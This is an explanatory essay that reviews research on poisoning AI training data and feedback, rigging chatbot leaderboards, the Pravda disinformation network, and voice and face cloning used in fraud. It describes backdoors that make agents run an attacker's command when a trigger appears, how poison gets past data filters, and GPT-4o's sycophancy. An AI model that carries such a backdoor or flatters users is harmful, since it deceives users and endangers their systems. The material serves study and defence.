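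The experiment did not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial chatbot. The poison made the models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the researchers tested them before any post-training. A similar backdoor made another model switch from English to German, but it slowly weakened when they continued training that model on clean text. The researchers also put the poison directly into the training data. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says getting text into that data is the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make the page longer.

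The constant number may not hold generally either. In the experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to poison varied with its size and how far it had been trained.

### Getting past the filters

Website comments offer one way into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would get there. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the tools that developers of an open model had used to prepare their data. For a randomly chosen page, the chance of success is

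P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. But most of the failures come from pages without comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments, if no site blocked or deleted them.

The filters score whole pages for signs of quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia. A comment under a good article benefits from the article's score, much as a cuckoo's egg benefits from being in a warbler's nest. Online advertisements don't get this advantage, because the crawler saves each page before its advertisements load.

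Combining this estimate with the figure of 250 documents is imperfect because Graf and colleagues' comments were readable and averaged 38 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents contained long stretches of gibberish. Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, such rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

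### Whether the effect survives post-training

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on comments that favoured one well-known company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1 per cent poison raised this share by 19 percentage points. Clean post-training reduced the difference from an unpoisoned model to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, so post-training seemed to remove more of it from larger models.

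Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They poisoned the pretraining data with ordinary-looking technical documents that stated as fact that a certain trigger called for a certain command, which would download and run a program of the attacker's choice. All the post-training data was clean.

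One trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. With this trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The middle model did so on 51.9 per cent and the smallest on 13.1 per cent. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model did so on 10.5 per cent.

This measure is generous to the attacker. If the command appeared in one attempt out of 32 on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 attempts would be

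1 − (31/32)³² ≈ 0.64.

The measure is relevant to the threat because an attacker who reaches many users may need only one success, but it greatly overstates the risk of any single request.

The two studies' results may differ because the implanted behaviours were different. Hu and colleagues' trigger never appeared in clean post-training, so that training had little opportunity to correct the response. A general preference for Boeing, however, can shift whenever a model learns to answer questions more neutrally. The form of the poison also mattered. When Hu and colleagues demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations instead of stating it as a fact, the largest model's figure fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent. Neither explanation has been tested directly on the same models.

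Hu and colleagues' strongest result also required far more than 250 documents, since their 0.1 per cent corresponds to roughly 500,000. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker relying on comments would have to try about 380 million random pages to place that many. With only 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of requests, and that figure comes from a single training run.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a plan. But the defender still has to find the backdoor, and Hu and colleagues' poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is.

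### Poisoned ratings

Research from 2024 showed that people with access to a collection of ratings could use it to implant behaviour in a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a dishonest rater reverses preferences so that a trigger word later makes the model give unusually long answers. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data was enough to implant a harmful backdoor. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which misleading the training process could require adding many ratings. Backdoors may need fewer poisoned ratings because honest raters never encounter the trigger, while an attempt to change a model's general behaviour has to outweigh the honest ratings.

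In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied how ordinary users, who are more clearly outsiders than a developer's paid raters, could exploit the buttons for approving or disapproving of an answer. A user cannot write the model's answer but can ask it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approve the answer only when it is false. If a developer trains on that feedback, the model may come to prefer the false statement in other conversations too.

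The researchers tried this on open models with about 7 billion parameters, mixing the attacker's feedback with ordinary ratings. One false claim was about an invented animal. The table shows the results of their main experiments.

| What the attacker tried to change | Poisoned share of feedback | Form of the test | Answers with the false claim or unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | None | Multiple choice about the animal | 5% |
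| Belief in the animal | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 51–65% |
| Belief in the animal | 200 of 2,000 | Open question | No clear change |
| Belief in the animal or false news | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | 16% |
| Security of code | 200 of 2,000 | Request to write code | 60% |

Here too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34 to 73 per cent. But these were multiple-choice questions. On open questions, which people normally ask chatbots, the effect was modest even when half the collection was poisoned. The code result is more worrying because the model could already write the program in the unsafe way, and the poisoning only had to make it do so more often.

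The training method also mattered. Hillel and colleagues call the results under a second common method comparable, but they report an effect of only 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions.

Both methods train the model directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model, so the experiment did not show that users can alter one. Nobody has publicly documented an outsider doing so in a deployed system. This is limited reassurance, since companies rarely publish the feedback they collect and a successful attacker would have good reason to stay quiet.

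Hillel and colleagues mention OpenAI's April 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in GPT-4o as a sign of the risks of learning from feedback. This problem can arise without an attacker. The users who approve of flattering answers are the people whose satisfaction the ratings are supposed to measure, so the case is closer to the ordinary proxy failure that John and colleagues describe.

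### Rigged leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Anonymity is meant to prevent people from voting for a favourite, but a voter can try to recognise a model by its answers.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about a thousand votes could change the rankings in an offline simulation. That figure assumes the site has no protection against automated voting.

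A rigger who votes only when the favoured model appears wastes most of the available comparisons. If the site picks pairs at random from K models, a given model appears in a share

2 / K

of them, or 2 per cent when K is 100. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that voting in every comparison worked better in its simulations. The leaderboard calculates all the ratings together, so a vote against a close rival can help the favourite even when the favourite isn't taking part. An unusual voting pattern around one model is then a less reliable sign of rigging.

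Chatbot Arena's developers worked with the first group of researchers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast anyone could vote and a way of detecting malicious users, and it began to add logins and tests to tell people from software. According to the researchers, these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. Both studies used simulations, so neither is evidence that anyone has rigged the live rankings. If a developer trained a model on the same votes, riggers could influence it more directly, but neither study simulated this.

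### The Pravda network

The best-known real campaign that may be aimed at AI training is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than write their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, copied in the AI Incident Database. It warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate that at least one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

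In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a different test the following month and reported a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

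| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Answers repeating a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | Based on 15 false stories that the network had spread | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure claims from Pravda sites | 5% (21 of 416) |

The choice of chatbots and questions may explain much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its rules for classifying answers, for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own sample was small, and they call their study preliminary. Neither percentage measures how often an ordinary user would encounter such a claim, because both groups chose questions about known falsehoods.

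Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8 per cent. All 34 were responses to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none came from the three questions on widely debunked claims. The researchers therefore attribute the links to data voids. They argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots in general, its links should have appeared across all types of question.

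That argument is good evidence that Pravda sites do not dominate web searches, but it is weaker evidence about training. A model that learned a false claim in pretraining could repeat it without linking to anything. Only four of the 21 answers that repeated a false claim used a Pravda link to support it, so such links cannot explain the other 17. By the study's percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers, while Copilot provided nearly all the links to Pravda sites. The audit cannot show whether Gemini invented the claims, found them on other sites or learned them in training.

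The dispute is partly about the term "LLM grooming", which people apply to both training data and retrieved data. The Decoder describes it as manipulating training data. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating the data chatbots retrieve, and in a later summary Sadeghi defines grooming as getting content into what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". By that definition, a Pravda page that fills a data void and turns up in an answer counts as successful grooming. Lawfare also treats data voids and grooming as compatible explanations, since some false stories reach chatbots as a side effect of spreading widely and others through deliberate targeting. A data void can explain why a page turns up in an answer whether or not anyone published it for that purpose.

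Pravda's 3.6 million articles have had little demonstrable effect on training, even though 250 documents were enough to affect the models in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Unlike the trigger in that experiment, Pravda's stories about Ukraine appear alongside a vast amount of other text on the same subject. This makes them more like Graf and colleagues' comments about Boeing, whose influence post-training mostly removed. Developers' filters may also have discarded many of the articles as duplicates or low-quality text.

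Later checks have not settled the matter. In November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot were each asked two of NewsGuard's questions, and both called the claims false, but the University of Technology Sydney article that reports this test describes it as anecdotal (UTS, 2025). *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) audited the broader problem of chatbots presenting Russian state media as sources, so it doesn't provide a new rate for the Pravda network.

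Removing the Pravda sites from the training data might not be enough to keep their claims out. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited the sites, and developers rely heavily on Wikipedia for training. Researchers could test whether the claims have reached a model through training by switching off web search and putting the same questions to versions trained before and after the articles appeared. A false claim that only the later version repeats would be much better evidence of poisoned training than a link to one of the sites in an answer.

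## Which human trust cues do synthetic faces and voices exploit?

A cloned voice is aimed directly at a person, whereas poisoned training data affects people later, through the model trained on it. The target of an impersonation has to judge who is contacting them by cues such as a familiar voice, a face on a video call or a colleague's writing style. These cues were good evidence of identity when hardly anyone but the real person could produce them.

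### What a familiar voice used to show

A voice depends on the speaker's body and lifelong habits, so a stranger used to need a rare talent for impressions to pass for somebody's daughter on the telephone. A live video call would have required a lookalike as well. Fluent writing in a manager's style was easier to fake, but the forger had to know the language well and study the manager's messages. These cues were reliable because imitating them took skill and effort.

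Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, measured how far a clone undermines the first of these cues. They cloned the voices of 220 US residents. Without mentioning AI, they played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same person" for 100 per cent of pairs from one real speaker, 83 per cent of pairs that combined a real clip with a clone of the same speaker, and 11 per cent of pairs from two people with similar voices.

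By these figures, listeners were about nine times as likely to perceive a match with the right speaker as with a similar-sounding stranger, but only 1.2 times as likely as with a clone. The listeners had never met the speakers, and someone who has known a voice for years might notice more.

### How cloning removes the cost

A developer trains a speech model on recordings of many people so that it learns how voices vary. A user then uploads a short sample of one person's speech and types any sentence, and the model produces audio of that sentence in the person's voice. Bukingolts (2025) reports in *Mimetic AI Systems* that by 2020 some models needed only 15 seconds of audio. The person imitated need not appear in the training data, so a stranger could imitate a private individual using a voicemail greeting or a video clip.

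Voice cloning has also become cheaper. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, a service that offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. Once someone has cloned a voice, generating another sentence or targeting another victim costs almost nothing extra.

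Chatbots have also made a person's writing easier to imitate. The FBI warns that they can quickly produce official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026).

Voice cloning copies only what a recording contains, so some other cues remain useful. Colman's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* describes an attempted fraud at Ferrari in which the caller used a clone of chief executive Benedetto Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The call ended when an executive asked a question that only Vigna could have answered. Such questions work until the answer turns up in a hacked mailbox or on social media. Calling back on a known number tests who controls that line, however convincing the first caller sounded, and a meeting in person still requires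 someone to be physically present.

### Can listeners hear the difference?

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or AI-generated. These listeners correctly identified 67.4 per cent of the real voices and 60.8 per cent of the clones. They were more accurate when clips were longer or the speech was unscripted. The clips lasted 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 40 seconds for the false Biden call, so a fake call may give listeners more evidence than these clips did.

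*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of synthetic voice with human recordings. Fifty people in the UK heard 40 human voices mixed with 40 generic AI voices, which were not modelled on any particular person. They judged 81 per cent of the human voices to be human, but only 41 per cent of the AI voices. Another 50 people heard the same human recordings mixed with clones of the same speakers. They judged 62 per cent of the human voices and 58 per cent of the clones to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and other flaws from all the clips, which probably deprived listeners of some useful cues.

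*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reused the voice clones from that experiment. Its 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, judged both voices and faces better than chance. They had first heard labelled examples and done a few practice questions with feedback, which may explain why they did better than Lavan and colleagues' listeners. The study found no evidence that people good at spotting synthetic faces were also good at spotting synthetic voices. Confidence predicted accuracy for faces but not for voices, so feeling sure about a caller is little protection.

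### Can viewers see the difference?

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, showed 315 people a selection from 400 real and 400 synthetic faces. The viewers classified 48.2 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, an image generator trained against a second program that classifies images as real or generated. These faces belonged to no real person, so viewers could judge only whether each one looked like a photograph of someone.

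A fake of a known person has to resemble a face viewers already know, but that familiarity may not help them detect it. For *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT produce new images of 100 celebrities and mixed them with real photographs. The 115 viewers were right 52 per cent of the time. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of recognising a real photograph as real rose from 59 per cent for the least familiar celebrities to 79 per cent for the most familiar, while the chance of spotting a fake fell from 34 to 29 per cent. Knowing a face well apparently made people more willing to accept any good likeness of it.

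Another group, who saw each image between two photographs labelled as real, spotted more of the fakes. People looking at a suspicious picture online seldom know that the pictures they compare it with are real.

A more recent experiment contradicts the claim that people can't tell synthetic faces from real ones. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found that 54 people classified about 65 per cent of each kind correctly, even though the researchers had removed the colour and hair. Most participants mentioned skin texture as a clue. The images came from a different generator and the sample was small, so the result doesn't show that people have become better at telling them apart.

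The likelihood ratio used earlier for animals puts these results on one scale. Here it is the share of fakes that people called fake divided by the share of real items they called fake. Half the items were fake in every row.

| Experiment | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 59% | 19% | 3.1 |
| Voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 33% | 1.9 |
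| Voice clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 42% | 38% | 1.1 |
| Invented faces (Sulimani and colleagues) | 65% | 35% | 1.8 |
| Invented faces from ChatGPT (Kramer and colleagues) | 20% | 38% | 0.5 |
| Celebrities (Kramer and colleagues) | 32% | 30% | 1.1 |
| Celebrities beside two labelled photographs (Kramer and colleagues) | 56% | 38% | 1.5 |

A ratio of 1 means the verdict provides no information. At 0.5, a face that someone calls fake is more likely to be real than one they call real. Even the best ratio in the table is far below 10, the ratio for the imaginary detector in the section on animals.

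The evidence on video is more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did only slightly better than chance with videos of people talking, but also a large study of fabricated political speeches in which accuracy was at least 80 per cent. Viewers of political speeches usually know the speaker and the kind of thing he says. People in that study did worse with only the sound, so video seems to give a careful viewer some extra evidence. All these viewers knew they were looking for fakes, unlike somebody joining an ordinary work call.

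### What training changes

The headline figures make training people to look for flaws seem more helpful than it is. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave participants about five minutes of instruction, which pointed out faults such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth and then let them practise on up to 20 faces with feedback. Untrained people recognised 31 per cent of synthetic faces as fake, and trained people 51 per cent. Among super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, the figures were 41 and 64 per cent.

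Some of that gain arose because trained participants were more likely to call any face fake. In a second test, participants saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the synthetic one, so extra suspicion could not help. Super-recognisers scored 64 per cent with training and 54 per cent without it. Untrained ordinary viewers scored 42 per cent, meaning they more often took the synthetic face for the real one. Training removed that tendency, but the trained viewers' score of 48 per cent was still no better than chance.

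This training also depends on faults that a later generator may not produce. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3, the successor to the generator used in Nightingale and Farid's study, and their untrained viewers did worse than those in earlier research.

### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, paid fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.5 million in Colman, $25.6 million in Fortune, 2024). According to the police account in the South China Morning Post, the fraud began in mid-January with a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK and mentioned a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), but he dropped his doubts after a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues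 he knew.

Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The fraud was discovered when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. It was reported to the police on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

| Step | Cue the fraudsters probably relied on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Message about a secret transaction | The sender's name and rank | The employee was suspicious, but the secrecy gave him a reason not to ask around |
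| Video call with the "chief financial officer" | A familiar face and voice | He dropped his doubts |
| Other "colleagues" on the same call | Several people who seemed to agree | The call looked like an ordinary meeting |
| Instructions to make 15 transfers | The authority of someone he now believed to be genuine | He paid |
| His own contact with headquarters | None, because the fraudsters did not control this channel | The fraud came to light |

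Colman's version, in which the employee noticed nothing unusual, leaves out the most informative detail. The written message alone did not convince the employee, who was already suspicious before the call. The faces and voices overcame that suspicion, probably because the employee treated the call as a check on the message. But the same fraudsters were behind both. The extra colleagues on the call added no independent evidence either, much as the same false telephone number on three websites may come from one scammer.

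Arup told the South China Morning Post that none of its internal systems had been compromised, so the fraudsters apparently needed only the employee's trust. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million. If they were similar in size, a call to headquarters after the first would have saved more than 90 per cent of the money.

### What the loss figures cover

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4 per cent of all losses in the report, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. Callers posing as a relative in distress often target people over 60. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

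The total combines voice clones with false social media profiles, identity documents, videos and written emails, so these figures do not show how much money cloned voices or faces obtained. Investment fraud accounted for about $632 million of the total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves about $261 million for everything else, including family-emergency calls and impersonated executives. An investment fraud may use a celebrity's cloned face, or it may instead use an invented adviser or a chatbot's fluent messages.

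The total also doesn't show how much AI contributed, since some victims might have paid without it. The FBI thinks the figure may be too low, because it depends on complaints that mention AI and victims may never learn that a voice was synthetic. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, has no separate entry for AI in its list of the ten costliest crime types. Losses involving AI are instead included in categories such as investment fraud ($8.6 billion) and business email compromise ($3 billion), in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to obtain payments.

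### Copies of one person, or exaggerated signals?

Biology suggests two explanations for the success of these fakes. One is that they imitate a particular individual. A cloning service can do this on demand, making a new forgery from each sample. Few animal mimics can; a cuckoo finch, for example, cannot redesign her eggs for each prinia nest.

The other explanation is that synthetic faces and voices are supernormal stimuli, exaggerated signals that get a stronger response than the natural ones. Some birds, for instance, will try to sit on an oversized artificial egg instead of their own. A supernormal stimulus should therefore do better than the original, which a copy of an individual should at best match.

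For known people, the results are consistent with imitation. Viewers judged 68 per cent of Kramer and colleagues' synthetic celebrity images to be real, compared with 70 per cent of the genuine photographs. Lavan and colleagues' voice clones were also about as convincing as the human voices. Lavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which listeners judged the clone of a familiar voice more favourably the more it resembled the real speaker, which suggests that listeners respond to the likeness.

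People sometimes take invented faces for real more often than they do real ones. In a study by Kramer and colleagues, viewers judged 80 per cent of ChatGPT's faces of non-existent people to be real, compared with 62 per cent of genuine photographs. People also tend to rate synthetic faces more favourably on character and looks.

| Rating | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of invented faces (1–7) | 4.58 | 3.55 |
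| Trustworthiness of generic AI voices (0–100) | 57.9 | 53.8 |
| Trustworthiness of voice clones (0–100) | 58.9 | 57.1 (may be chance) |
| Dominance of generic AI voices (0–100) | 58.1 | 40.4 |
| Dominance of voice clones (0–100) | 49.4 | 44.0 |

The attractiveness ratings are from Sulimani and colleagues, and the rest are from Lavan and colleagues. In Nightingale and Farid's study, 223 people also rated synthetic faces 7.7 per cent more trustworthy than real ones. More of the real faces were smiling, so smiles cannot explain the difference, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. Nightingale and Farid suggest that synthetic faces are closer to the average face, which people tend to trust.

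If so, "supernormal" is a loose description, because an average face lies in the middle of the natural range, not outside it like an oversized egg. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, suggests that AI content may seem real because it exaggerates features of the real thing, but notes that research on voices has not always found this effect. Lavan and colleagues' generic voices fit this explanation poorly, because listeners trusted them slightly more than human voices but found them much less human.

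Rating a face as slightly more trustworthy is also very different from sending money. The higher rating could matter for false profiles, where there is no original to compare the face with. Before the 2020 US election, for example, a high-school student gave a fictional congressional candidate a synthetic face, and Twitter verified the account. But in the Arup fraud and in calls from a supposed relative, the victim responds to a particular person's face or voice, and the evidence for imitation is much stronger than the evidence for exaggeration.

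### When people dismiss genuine recordings

Honest speakers may lose credibility as fakes spread, just as wasps lose protection when harmless insects mimic their colours. In one form of this, which Nightingale and Farid call the liar's dividend, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. They consider this perhaps the greatest threat from deepfakes, but their three experiments did not test it.

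The best evidence that convincing fakes make people doubt genuine recordings comes from Lavan and colleagues, whose listeners accepted the same human voices as real much more often when they heard them among generic AI voices than among clones. The researchers suggest that real voices seemed especially convincing beside the poor fakes, while listeners who heard the clones began to doubt their own judgement. Warnings can have a similar effect. Ivory and colleagues cite training that made people more sceptical of faces but no more accurate. In Kramer and colleagues' experiments, labelled photographs helped viewers catch fakes but also made them reject more genuine images.

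Listeners with such doubts would mostly suspect genuine callers, because most calls are genuine. Suppose 10 calls in 1,000 use a clone and a listener judges them as Barrington and colleagues' participants did. The listener would correctly suspect 6 of the 10 clones and wrongly suspect about 323 of the 990 genuine callers, so fewer than one suspicion in 50 would be correct.

Participants in these studies knew that some items were fake, so people probably behave differently outside an experiment. Even with that warning, many participants leaned towards answering "real". Ivory and colleagues connect this with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume a message is honest until something makes them suspicious. The quality of the fakes also seems to have affected listeners' doubt more than the share of fakes did. When Lavan and colleagues mixed both kinds of synthetic voice with the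 human ones, two-thirds of the clips were fake, yet listeners still accepted 72 per cent of the human voices. They accepted fewer in the experiment where only half the clips were fake but all the fakes were clones.

These experiments don't test what happens when a politician claims that an embarrassing recording is fake. The listeners heard only a few seconds of an unknown voice and had no stake in the answer. A voter may have witness accounts and other recordings to consider, and may strongly want to believe one side.

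## Does the contest over AI signals go the way biology predicts?

Biology suggests four things to expect once outsiders exploit a proxy. First, gaming should make the proxy unstable, increase the amount of signalling and lead regulators to add new criteria. Second, receivers should discount a signal when fakes are common. Listeners who start to doubt real voices after hearing good clones react much as predators do when harmless insects in wasp colours become common. Third, victims should turn to signals that are hard to copy. Fourth, detection and evasion should each improve in response to the other.

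### More rules and more signalling

Search engines and publishers have long fought such contests. Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page, so publishers repeated popular search terms. When engines began treating links as endorsements, publishers set up link farms, groups of sites that link to one another to look popular. Google bans both practices in its current spam policies, along with many that exploit other signals.

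| Proxy | How publishers exploit it | Google's name for the offence |
|---|---|---|
| Words that match the search | Repeating keywords, or hiding them in white text on a white background | Keyword stuffing; hidden text |
| Links from other sites | Buying links, exchanging them or creating them with software | Link spam |
| A page for every likely search | Producing many pages of little value | Scaled content abuse; doorway abuse |
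| The standing of the whole site | Buying a lapsed web address, or placing a page on an established site | Expired domain abuse; breach of the site reputation policy |

Google's rules about whole sites show why adding a criterion rarely ends the contest. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. This makes it harder to pass off a single bad page as good, but it gives outsiders a reason to get their pages onto a good site. Google's examples of this include casino pages on a site that used to belong to an elementary school and sponsored reviews of payday loans on an educational site.

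Outside the European Economic Area, a human reviewer at Google can take action against pages that borrow a site's reputation in this way. Inside it, Google may rank the pages on their own merits, separately from the rest of the site. This removes the advantage the outsider gained from the site's reputation but adds no penalty.

Other rules have become broader. In March 2024 Google shifted its policy's focus from automatically generated text to the purpose of the pages, banning mass production of pages to manipulate rankings, whether software, people or both wrote them (Google, 2024).

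On 15 May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results. Gizmodo reported that the definition had not mentioned AI before. According to PPC Land (2026), the edit clarified that existing rules apply to AI answers and added no new ones. A publisher who buys links or hides text to influence Google's AI Overviews therefore risks the same penalties as one who does so to rank higher in the ordinary results. Google can rank the site lower or remove it from the results, but the rule doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Perplexity.

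This history is good evidence that regulators add criteria. It is weaker evidence of instability, because a list of banned practices doesn't show how well or how long each one worked. Google does keep changing its enforcement. For example, it finished rolling out a spam update in June 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*.

Online hiring provides better evidence of escalation. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off digital tasks. They compared applications from January 2021 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those from then until July 2024.

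| Average | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Words per application | 89 | 111 |
| Minutes from opening the job post to applying | 1.47 | 1.08 |

Workers sent more and longer applications but spent less time on each. This resembles the case of the embryos whose hormone lasted longer, which gave a stronger signal without their producing more of it. Chatbots may not explain the whole change, since the platform also attracted more newcomers. The later figure for time spent covers only jobs posted from late March 2024 onwards.

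The prediction is borne out for added criteria and escalation, although the evidence of instability is thinner.

### Can competing publishers settle down?

A ranking contest has settled, or reached a Nash equilibrium, when no publisher can gain by changing its page while the others leave theirs alone. Two textbook models of contests suggest that whether a contest settles depends on how the ranker divides attention among publishers.

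Suppose two equally good publishers compete for traffic worth $100, and each can spend money on gaming the proxy. In a winner-takes-all ranking, whoever spends more gets all the traffic. If one spends $30, the other gains by spending $31, and they keep outbidding each other until the cost approaches $100. The publisher that is behind then does better to spend nothing, which lets the leader cut its spending to $1. The bidding then starts again, so no pair of fixed budgets is stable.

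The result is different if an answer engine cites publishers in proportion to their spending. When the traffic is worth V and publisher i spends xᵢ, that publisher earns

V · xᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼ − xᵢ.

With n equal publishers, none has a reason to change once each spends

V · (n − 1) / n².

Two publishers then spend $25 each, and each receives traffic worth $50. Ten publishers spend $9 each, and each receives traffic worth $10. Spending settles at these levels, but every publisher gets the same traffic as if nobody had spent anything, and ten publishers together spend 90 per cent of the traffic's total value.

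A list of links is closer to the winner-takes-all model when the top result takes most of the clicks. An answer that cites several pages is closer to the proportional model, so publishers may find it easier to settle there. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, cite research suggesting that the benefits of generative engine optimization (GEO) may diminish as more publishers adopt it, as they do in the proportional model.

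Both models assume that the spending never improves a page, but a publisher who rewrites a confusing page also helps its readers. Both also keep the ranking rule fixed. When a search company changes the rule, every publisher has a reason to adjust again, so a contest that could settle under one rule may never have time to.

### What happened to the tailored job application

The market for coding jobs is also a test of whether receivers give less weight to a signal that has become easy to produce. Before chatbots, a worker who wrote specifically about the job had to read the post and think about it. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score applications on nine points, including whether the worker had understood the task and avoided stock phrases. They gave no credit for tailoring if the worker had sent almost the same text with another application.

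Before ChatGPT, employers valued this signal highly. An application that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value the signal, because higher scores reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for the signal, and it no longer predicted which of the workers they hired would finish the job. When workers wrote applications with the platform's own AI tool, the applications with higher scores tended to have taken less effort.

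Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of that tool, which only some workers could use. Access to it made cover letters match job posts more closely. The correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer then fell by 52 per cent. The fall was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. Both studies use data from Freelancer.com, so they don't show that employers elsewhere reacted the same way.

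Capable workers can use AI to write applications too, so an AI-written application isn't necessarily fake. Applications lost their value as a signal because strong and weak applicants could now produce them with similar ease, which moved the likelihood ratio towards 1. Employers couldn't restore that ratio by reading more carefully.

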